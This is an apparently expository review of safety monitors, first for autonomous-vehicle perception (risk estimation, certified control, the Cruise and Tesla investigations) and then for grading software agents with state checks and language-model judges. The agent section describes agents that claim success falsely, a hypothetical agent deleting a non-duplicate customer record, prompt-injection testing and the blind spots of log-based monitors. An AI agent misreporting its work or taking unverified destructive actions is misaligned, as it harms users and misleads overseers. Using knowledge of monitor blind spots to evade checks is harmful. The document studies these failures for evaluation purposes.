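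The best method calculated the most likely set of faults from the estimated reliability of each test. It correctly classified 93% of possible faults as present or absent, but most are absent at any given moment, and its reported recall was only 67%. The training and test data came from the same ten kinds of scene, sampled every 0.3 seconds, so the results could be worse in unfamiliar scenes.

A much simpler method, which raises an alarm whenever any test fails, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the more elaborate method, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A car that only has to decide whether to slow down may therefore not need to identify which module is at fault.

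In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to brake to a stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the lidar failed to detect it. Two modules had failed in the same way, as in the third row of the table, but this time no radar detection conflicted with their output. A monitor that stored the earlier radar detection could have kept the alarm on.

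### When a perception error is dangerous

Perception errors are common, and most are harmless. If a car fails to detect a parked vehicle far from its planned path, braking would only inconvenience the passengers and the traffic behind. Later research therefore tries to estimate how much an error affects what the car is about to do.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare two versions of the scene. The perceived scene is what the car's software reports, and the plausible scene is a corrected version based on what the perception monitor has found, for example with a missing car added. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for each scene, assuming that the car follows its planned path. Each future gets a cost, which is higher when the car comes closer to a collision. With A for the cost in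 the perceived scene and B for the cost in the plausible scene, the risk due to the error is

R = P(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

The threshold θ is set so that nearly all futures in the perceived scene, say 99%, have costs below it. R is then the probability that a future which looks acceptable in the perceived scene is unacceptable in the plausible one.

The futures of the two scenes come from separate samples, so the monitor does not know which future in one scene corresponds to which in the other. It can still calculate a lower limit for R:

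R ≥ 1 − (share of plausible futures with costs up to θ) / 0.99

The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit on R exceeds 0.9. If the missing car is in the planned path and only 3% of plausible futures stay below θ, R is at least 0.97. If the missing car is parked far away and 98.5% of plausible futures stay below θ, the lower limit is less than 0.01.

The team tested this on 100 hand-designed scenarios in nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator. The car collided in 24 of them. The table compares the method with two simpler ones, using counts calculated from the published scores.

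| Alarm based on | Collisions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in risk due to the error | 22 of 24 | 5 of 76 |
| Probability of a collision | 22 of 24 | 57 of 76 |
| Worst possible movements of all vehicles | 23 of 24 | 71 of 76 |

The simpler methods raise so many false alarms partly because they react to any danger in the scene. If another car cuts in and the software detects it correctly, these methods may still raise an alarm because of an unrelated, harmless error. The new method also raised its first alarm an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision.

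These results need some caution because the 99% setting was the best of three, all tested on the same 100 scenarios. At the 90% setting, the method caught 23 collisions but raised about 19 false alarms. The study also adds an allowance for sampling error, about 0.039 with 1,000 futures, to the lower limit. This makes the guaranteed limit zero for any setting above about 96%, so the formal guarantee does not cover the 99% setting. Covering it would require about 15,000 futures per scene, and generating 1,000 already took most of the 0.29 seconds needed for each check.

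In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed the speed problem with SPARQ, a neural network that learns to predict the outcome of such a calculation. They made training examples from recorded drives in nuPlan's Las Vegas data, usually deleting a vehicle from the scene. A planner chose possible paths without the vehicle, and a program scored those paths with the vehicle restored. SPARQ learned to classify each path as safe, risky or critical. It can check about 256 paths in 24 milliseconds and suggest a safer one if the planned path is bad.

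SPARQ's accuracy and recall were both about 90%, averaged over the three classes. For critical paths alone, recall was 92% and precision was 72%, so about 28% of its critical alarms were false. Methods that assumed worst-case movements by the missing vehicle caught 92–99% of critical paths, but only 23–35% of their alarms were correct.

In both studies, the monitor had information that a car on the road would not. SPARQ was given the missing vehicle's state, and the plausible scenes in the 2023 study were the simulator's true scenes with a little noise, such as a position error of about 20 cm. The results therefore show how well the methods judge a known perception error, but not whether a car could discover the error. If a diagnostic graph wrongly identified the radar as faulty, as in the pedestrian example, the corrected scene would contain no pedestrian and the risk estimate would stay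 low.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall treats every missed error alike, so it cannot show how much danger a monitor removes. It also does not show how much the monitor interferes with the system's work. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. They give each moment a safety score and a mission score (for progress on the task), and add up the scores over the rest of the run. Averaged over many situations, the measures are:

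- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that perception errors cause without a monitor. Safety gain can be negative, for instance if false alarms make a car brake suddenly on a motorway.

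Suppose a network misinterprets 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor catches 40 of these errors but raises 95 false alarms. If every uncaught error subtracts one safety point and every false alarm subtracts one mission point, the safety gain per image is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.01 and the availability cost 0.095. The monitor appears to have removed 80% of the hazard.

But suppose the 40 errors it caught involved distant objects and were worth only 0.1 points each, while the 10 it missed involved pedestrians in the car's path and were worth a full point each. The safety gain is then 0.004 and the residual hazard is still 0.01, so the monitor has removed only 29% of the hazard, even though its recall is the same. Guerin and colleagues argue that many evaluations implicitly treat all errors as equally dangerous.

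All three measures require reference labels, so engineers can calculate them on labelled data, but a monitor cannot calculate them for itself once deployed. The results also apply only to the perception model and conditions tested.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor whose alarms people can understand. It groups driving conditions around typical examples and learns how often the perception system fails in each group. One example is clear weather on a city street in daytime, with an image contrast of 0.67. The match between the current conditions o and a typical example p is

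match = 1 / (1 + distance(o, p)² / σ²)

where σ measures how spread out the group is. The match is 1 for identical conditions and approaches 0 as they become more different. The monitor combines these groups into "if–then" rules that predict whether perception is likely to fail.

Engineers can also use the groups to see where the system can be trusted. If perception failed on 20 of 400 images in a group, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the driving data they tested, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors while maintaining availability. Its rules depend mainly on general conditions, so it is better suited to recognizing when failures are likely than to detecting a particular missed pedestrian on a clear day.

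### Can a monitor be simple enough to verify?

Most of the monitors described so far contain learned components or complicated software, which may also fail. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a car's monitor should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively. It should also be tolerant, intervening only when the planned action is dangerous, and sensitive, preventing accidents in a wide range of typical conditions.

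They argue that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, cannot be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable at once, because being both tolerant and sensitive takes perception software that is too complex to verify. For example, a monitor that uses lidar to detect obstacles in falling snow would be hard to verify if it included software that recognizes snowflakes. A simple monitor could instead brake when a certain share of the lidar points are too close. If that share is 10%, snow may stop the car on an empty road, but if it is 90%, the monitor may miss a motorcycle, which covers only a small part of the view.

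Existing systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking relies on fairly simple radar measurements but may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is hard to verify. The argument is a judgment about current technology rather than a proof, and a simple, reliable way of telling snow from obstacles would refute it for this example.

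Jackson and colleagues propose that the car's main controller should do the difficult work and give the monitor a certificate, a set of sensor readings that shows the planned action to be safe. Each reading carries a digital signature from the sensor, so the controller can select readings but can't invent them. To certify that the road ahead is clear, the controller removes the lidar points that it believes are snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that:

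- every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small

A lidar point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the points are close together and all beyond the stopping distance, there is no room for a nearer obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps between them. The monitor doesn't need to recognize snow, because if the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, this leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

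The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way and rejected them when the controller wrongly removed the lidar points on the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the team proved by hand that the code was correct. They also used an automated prover to check, for up to 100 lidar points, that a valid certificate rules out obstacles above the minimum size.

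There are several objections, some of which Jackson and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Missed obstacles.** The certificate rules out only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the gaps, so a thin pole could go undetected. A laser beam can also pass through clear glass and return from a wall behind it, which would make the path look clear.
- **Unnecessary stops.** The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also stops the car if a software error or very heavy snow prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate, even when the road is clear. Stopping may itself be dangerous.
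- **Traffic.** The certificate treats a moving car ahead like a wall. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. Drivers often follow at 60 metres, and the monitor would not allow this. Jackson and colleagues suggest that certificates could include more sophisticated rules about other vehicles.
- **Learned controllers.** A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no explicit reasons to put in a certificate.

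The first three objections concern sensitivity and tolerance, which certificates were meant to combine with verifiability. The model-car test supports the claim that the monitor can be small and verifiable, but the test is too limited to show that a full-sized car could also drive normally and avoid most accidents.

### Recorded data and closed loops

Many of the results above come from recorded data, where an alarm has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the rest of the run. The definition of safety gain in principle requires a closed-loop test, because it compares what happens after an alarm with what would have happened without one. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, so the evaluator has to assume the other.

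A monitor can look better than it is because people often assume that every error it catches is an accident avoided. In the deer scenario, an alarm half a second before the collision would have counted as a correct detection, although the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Tests on recorded data can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because missing an error that lasts a single frame may not affect how the car drives.

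False alarms also have consequences that recorded data do not show. SPARQ can run 42 times a second and has a reported false-positive rate of 8.1%, so a car that acted on every result could get more than three false alarms per second in scenes like those in the test. Errors in successive frames tend to be similar, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts, during which the car might brake or change lanes unnecessarily. Each manoeuvre would put the car in a situation that is not in the recording.

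The 2023 nuPlan study was partly closed-loop. The simulated vehicles reacted to each other, but pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The monitor's alarms did not trigger the brakes, so the study measured the time from the first alarm to the collision. Rerunning each scenario with the alarms connected to the brakes would show how many of the 24 collisions they could prevent and how many new problems the 5 false alarms would cause.

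## Investigations of deployed vehicles

After a crash on a public road, investigators cannot look up the true state of the scene or run it again. They reconstruct what happened from recordings, physical traces and witnesses, and use that reconstruction as the reference verdict. Comparing it with the vehicle's logs can show where the software went wrong.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres (20 feet) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned: a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators.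 The table follows Exponent's timeline, with time measured from when the taxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | What the taxi's systems did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | Tracked both, but did not predict that either would enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the taxi's lane | Tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | She lay in front of the taxi | Detected something in the way and began to brake and steer |
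| 0 s | The front bumper hit her at about 30 km/h | Registered a collision, but on the side of the taxi |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel ran over her | Activated the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.8 s | The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second | Began to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Her body resisted the taxi's movement | Activated traction control |
| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Diagnosed a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop |
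| 8.8 s | The taxi came to rest | – |

The taxi pulled over because its software had the wrong location for the impact. The collision detector located impacts using the last tracked positions of nearby objects, which came from the lidar sensors. Just before contact, their view of the pedestrian was almost completely blocked. They detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. Because the software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, the taxi pulled over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop.

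A mistake in the taxi's map also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly or the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

The software had also stopped recognizing the pedestrian as a person, but Exponent found that this did not affect the pull-over, because after a collision the system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. This precaution did not protect against errors about where the impact had occurred.

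Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed, and the taxi's self-diagnosis had reported no degraded state just before the crash. The self-diagnosis did end the dragging, but only because it misclassified the uneven wheel rotation as a malfunction. According to Luu's published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software could have moved the taxi up to 100 feet, five times as far as it went.

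A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, whereas the elbow behind the toaster was hidden from every sensor. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A monitor that combined the camera image with the brake and traction events might have detected that someone was under the taxi. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

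It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But it also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, and the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that. To use those two seconds, the taxi would have had to brake for a collision in the next lane while its own lane was still clear. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

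Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *Automated Driving System* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes the company's statement that, with the update, the taxi "would have remained stationary". NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognize when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. This system is a perception monitor of the kind described in the previous section, but in everyday use on millions of cars.

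NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in some cases the system did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its view, and in others it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

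Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), up from 2.4 million. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them ask for the measurements that an outsider would need to judge the monitor:

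- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for two versions of the detector
- the conditions that the system cannot recognize
- the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- the distance driven each month with FSD and in other modes

The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who overlooks the alert is no safer, even if the detector works. The letter then asks whether changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. The question does not establish that they did.

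Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The July letter appears to be the regulator's latest published step, so there is still no official finding on whether the system has a safety defect. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) still treated the investigation as open on 5 December 2026, but it is weak evidence because it was generated by AI.

The nine crashes are not enough to calculate the detector's miss rate, because NHTSA selected only drives that ended in a crash. This leaves out drives on which the system gave a timely warning and drives on which it failed to warn but no crash followed. If Tesla supplies the counts in the first item of the list, NHTSA could calculate recall and the false-alarm rate. Both would still depend on how Tesla decided whether the view was really degraded in each case.

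### Cars that enter junctions on red

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into FSD, this time over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the investigation covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

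Some owners complained that FSD had misread traffic lights, while others said that it had not come to a complete stop at a red one. These complaints suggest two different failures. A monitor that checks the rule "never enter on red" against the software's own classification of the light will catch the violation if the software recognizes the red light and the car drives on anyway, but will miss it if the software classifies the light as green. NHTSA would need the cars' logs, not just the complaints, to find out which failure was more common.

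### Where the facts come from

The Cruise case shows that a reference verdict can take a long time to establish. The table lists the main sources of information about the crash, with times from the Quinn Emanuel report and Luu's notes.

| Source | When it was available | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-second video | Within a minute | The moments after the impact, with sound | Most of the pull-over |
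| 14-second video | 3 minutes later | The Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the taxi's path | The pull-over |
| Fire department statement | Overnight | A woman trapped under a driverless car | The Nissan |
| Photographs of the scene | 2:23 a.m. | A trail of blood along the taxi's path | Why the taxi had moved |
| 45-second video from nine cameras | 2:14 a.m., but staff learned of it at 6:28 | The impact and the dragging | What the software had registered |
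| One-day report to NHTSA | The next afternoon | The collision | The dragging |
| Ten-day report to NHTSA | 11 October | The collision | The dragging |
| 30-day report to NHTSA | 2 November | The collision and the dragging | The full technical analysis |
| Exponent's review | 12 December | The software's errors, step by step | Details that Cruise redacted |

The early accounts either overstated or understated the taxi's role. The fire department's statement omitted the Nissan, which made the taxi appear to be the only cause. Cruise staff had the 14-second video, which showed that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, and they concentrated on correcting the news coverage. Meanwhile, the communications team drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was false.

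By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company still left it out of two mandatory crash reports. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. Products Liability Law Reporter also describes the omissions in both reports. Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The company also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them. Anyone who had used the original versions as reference labels would have had incomplete descriptions.

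Mandatory reports can also arrive very late. One of the Tesla crashes, which was fatal, happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024, seven months later. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the actual number of crashes in poor visibility could be higher than nine.

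Police reports and insurance claims do not normally record what a vehicle's software had detected. In their report on the San Francisco crash, police found the Nissan driver "most at fault", but that explains little about why the taxi drove on. Insurance claims can reveal collisions that the police never recorded, but only if someone makes a claim.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also could not establish exactly what the company's remote assistance staff had seen that evening. According to interview notes from an earlier internal review, one of them saw and heard "the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote staff it contacted.

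Near misses are even harder to identify afterward. If a Tesla's monitor gives no warning in fog but the driver takes over just in time, there is no crash to report. Companies keep some records of such events. NHTSA's review of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. But those records would probably omit a conflict that neither the software nor a person noticed.

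The company under investigation often controls the evidence. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete, so outsiders cannot check the reconstruction against the complete logs. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two. These problems do not make the timeline wrong, and both reports include findings unflattering to Cruise.

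### How often a known failure happens

The Cruise investigation leaves little doubt that a collision detector can misjudge where an impact occurred and cause a car to drive on with a person underneath. Engineers can use the case to design a test for the same failure in other vehicles, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often the failure happens.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles at the time of the crash. If such events happen independently at a constant rate, one event in 5 million miles is compatible with rates from one every 0.9 million miles to one every 200 million. Cruise's range falls within these limits, but it must depend on assumptions beyond the single crash.

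Crash statistics from a large fleet can measure rates much more precisely. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compared its crashes through June 2026 with those expected of human drivers in five US metropolitan areas. Over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

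These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. With counts this large, chance cannot explain the difference, but the size of the reduction depends on how well the human benchmark matches the places and conditions the taxis drive in.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large overall reduction in crashes, though an average over several cities can hide a problem in one of them. The study examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

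The statistics also depend on the reporting rules. Waymo's figures draw on the mandatory crash reports to NHTSA, and the rules for those reports changed in June 2025, according to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025). Such a change can alter the number of reported crashes even if the cars drive as before. The same notes show that the data were published about two and a half months after the period they cover ended.

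### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's results are strong evidence that its taxis are involved in fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers are, but they do not show whether the software recognized danger when it arose. A trip may end without a crash because the software noticed a cyclist and braked, because the cyclist swerved, or because no cyclist was there, and crash rates do not distinguish these cases. A crash does not show that the software missed the danger either, since it may have recognized that another driver was about to hit the taxi from behind but had no way to avoid it.

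Even a serious fault can have little effect on the overall crash rate. If a fault in Waymo's cars caused one additional injury crash every 10 million miles, the highest rate in Cruise's estimate, it would add 27 crashes over 270 million miles. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 79%. The dragging in San Francisco would not have added to the count, because the taxi had already hit the pedestrian and the whole event would count as one injury crash. It could only have moved the crash into a more serious category.

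Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. To measure how reliably a live monitor recognizes danger, a company would also have to examine a random sample of ordinary drives, including those on which no alarm sounded. Reviewers could label the dangerous moments in the full recordings without seeing the monitor's output, then compare their labels with that output. They would still miss any danger that the car's sensors did not record, unless roadside cameras or other vehicles had captured it.

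## Software agents graded by hidden environment state

A software agent is a language model that calls tools to do things like query a database, edit a file or click through a website. An evaluator can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems it acts on. Because those systems consist of data, the evaluator can read the true outcome directly by comparing the final database with the correct one, opening every file or running tests that the agent never saw. A monitor watching a deployed agent usually has only the tool calls, the tools' outputs, sometimes screenshots, and perhaps the model's written reasoning.

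### A deleted customer

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete duplicate customer records, and three records have the same name.

| ID | Name | Email | Last order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana Silva | ana@example.com | March |
| 207 | Ana Silva | ana@example.com | none |
| 318 | Ana Silva | a.silva@example.org | June |

Records 101 and 207 belong to the same person, and 318 belongs to someone else. The search tool returns only IDs and names, so the agent gets three entries for Ana Silva. It deletes 207 and 318 and replies that it has removed two duplicates.

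An environment-state check, which grades an agent by inspecting what it has changed, detects this easily because row 318 is in the correct final table but missing from the actual one.

The log contains one search with three results, two deletions that the database confirmed, and a reply that matches them. The log would be identical if all three records had shared an email address and both deletions had been right. As with the elbow behind the toaster, a monitor limited to this record cannot distinguish the two cases. The agent's written reasoning might help a little. If the agent wrote that 318 was "probably" a duplicate, a monitor could treat that as a warning, but it still couldn't check the guess against the data.

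The monitor could settle the matter with one more query if it fetched the email addresses before the deletion. Counting the rows afterwards would not help, because the table is two rows shorter in either case. Once the rows are gone, the monitor would need a backup or another table that still refers to the missing customer, such as the one that holds the June order.

### How benchmarks check the final state

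The most thorough check compares the entire final database with the correct one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, does this by comparing hashes of the two databases. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes, so the comparison also catches damage that nobody thought to look for. But harmless differences can also cause an agent to fail. An agent that deleted record 101 and kept 207 would also have removed the duplicate, but it would fail unless the designers had allowed for both outcomes.

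Many benchmarks for websites and desktop software instead check selected facts. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) mentions scripts that check the final page's address, a record in the website's database or the contents of a file. Such a script accepts more than one correct outcome, but it can overlook side effects. If it checked only that record 207 was gone, it would pass the agent that also deleted record 318.

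A check on the final state also misses how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes this criticism of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. If a customer is eligible for a refund, an agent that issues it without checking eligibility leaves the database in the same state as an agent that checks first. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites two studies in which state-based checks gave credit to τ-bench runs that broke the procedure or returned nothing.

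A newer benchmark for business software, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), passes a run only if the agent took the required actions in the required order, gave the right response, changed the target records as intended, left the protected records alone and caused no prohibited effect. In the customer table, record 207 would be a target and record 318 would be protected. The benchmark keeps the result for each condition, so a developer can tell a wrong deletion from a missing step. However, someone has to write these conditions for every task.

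AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), AgentDojo can show whether the injected instructions changed what the agent did through its tools, but not whether anyone later repaired the damage. OS-Harm tests the safety of desktop agents using an automated judge that its developers validated against human annotations. OS-Harm scores therefore depend on how well the judge model can interpret the record.

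Even a script with full access to the environment can be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetitive loops. On the runs that were labelled twice, the experts agreed with each other about success 89.3% of the time. When the benchmarks' official checks accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one run, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the check rejected the answer because it required those three words alone.

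The table shows the effect on success rates for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks. The last column gives the rates when GPT-4o judged success from the records.

| Agent | Experts | Official checks | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The official checks underestimated every agent, while the judge overestimated them all. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

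### Judges that read only the record

Where no script exists to check the outcome, developers often ask a language model to read the record of a run and decide whether it succeeded. They use the verdicts to score agents and to select runs for training. In this research, precision normally means the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Accepting a failed run corresponds to a missed violation, and rejecting a successful one to a false alarm.

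None of the 12 judges tested on AgentRewardBench had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%. Judges based on newer models wrongly accept fewer runs but reject many more successful ones. In tests on the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found precision of 77–89% and recall of 35–65% for these judges.

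Judges often accept a failed run because they rely on the agent's own description of it. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and a judge without the screenshot could not detect the error. Other mistakes involve details of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, but the agent only put it in the basket, and the judge reported a purchase.

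Side effects are much harder to judge than success. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on AgentRewardBench with four versions of its input, and its precision in detecting side effects was between 6.5% and 7.2%. The published recall figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) having side effects, so a judge that flagged runs at random would have about the same precision. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* reached an F1 of 27–34% for side effects, but that test contained only 19 positive cases, so a few different verdicts would change the score noticeably.

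The same newer judges detected repetitive loops with an F1 of 84–90%. A loop is visible in the list of actions, but a side effect may involve a record the agent never opened, or depend on whether the user would have minded.

AgentHorizon tests judges on longer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Its 1,373 items come from 166 hours of recordings of people using desktop software. The annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves following each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a competent recording of the wrong task. In one of these, the finished logo contains a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asks for, and everything afterwards looks correct. The table gives results for the harder part of the benchmark, which has 227 valid and 301 failed items. "With tools" means the judge could search the record and open individual screenshots,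 but could not query the computer itself.

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole record at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

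The two setups with the best averages made very different errors, and for a safety monitor that difference matters more than the average. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted about 30 failed runs and rejected 64 valid ones, while Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record, accepted about 116 failed runs and rejected 14 valid ones.

These scores are for hard cases, because Lù and colleagues put an item in this part of AgentHorizon if three other models often judged it wrongly. GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6% on the easier part. The failed items also differ from most failures of real agents, which tend to include confused or abandoned steps. Stronger models have appeared since.

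Long records also cause practical problems. When OSWorld-Pro compared judges with human labels for each step, a single request could contain hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled requests that large. A live monitor would have to keep rereading such a record as it grew, or work from a summary.

### What the record has to contain

Mohammadi separated a judge's skill from the information it receives. He built a simulated support desk where a fixed script handles refund requests correctly, then introduced one fault at a time and replayed the run. This gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, all with exact labels. In 125 of the faulty runs, the customer got the wrong outcome, such as a refund of the wrong amount. In the other 175, the outcome was right but the agent had, for example, skipped the eligibility check or made up a promise in its reply.

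The table compares several ways of checking the runs. The first row follows from how Mohammadi defined the two groups of faults.

| Method | Faults with a wrong outcome caught | Faults with the right outcome caught | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final outcome | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight written rules applied to the log | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 14B model, request and reply only | 84% | 45% | 33% |
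| 14B model, every step | 98% | 77% | 0% |
| 8B model, every step | 100% | 98% | 100% |

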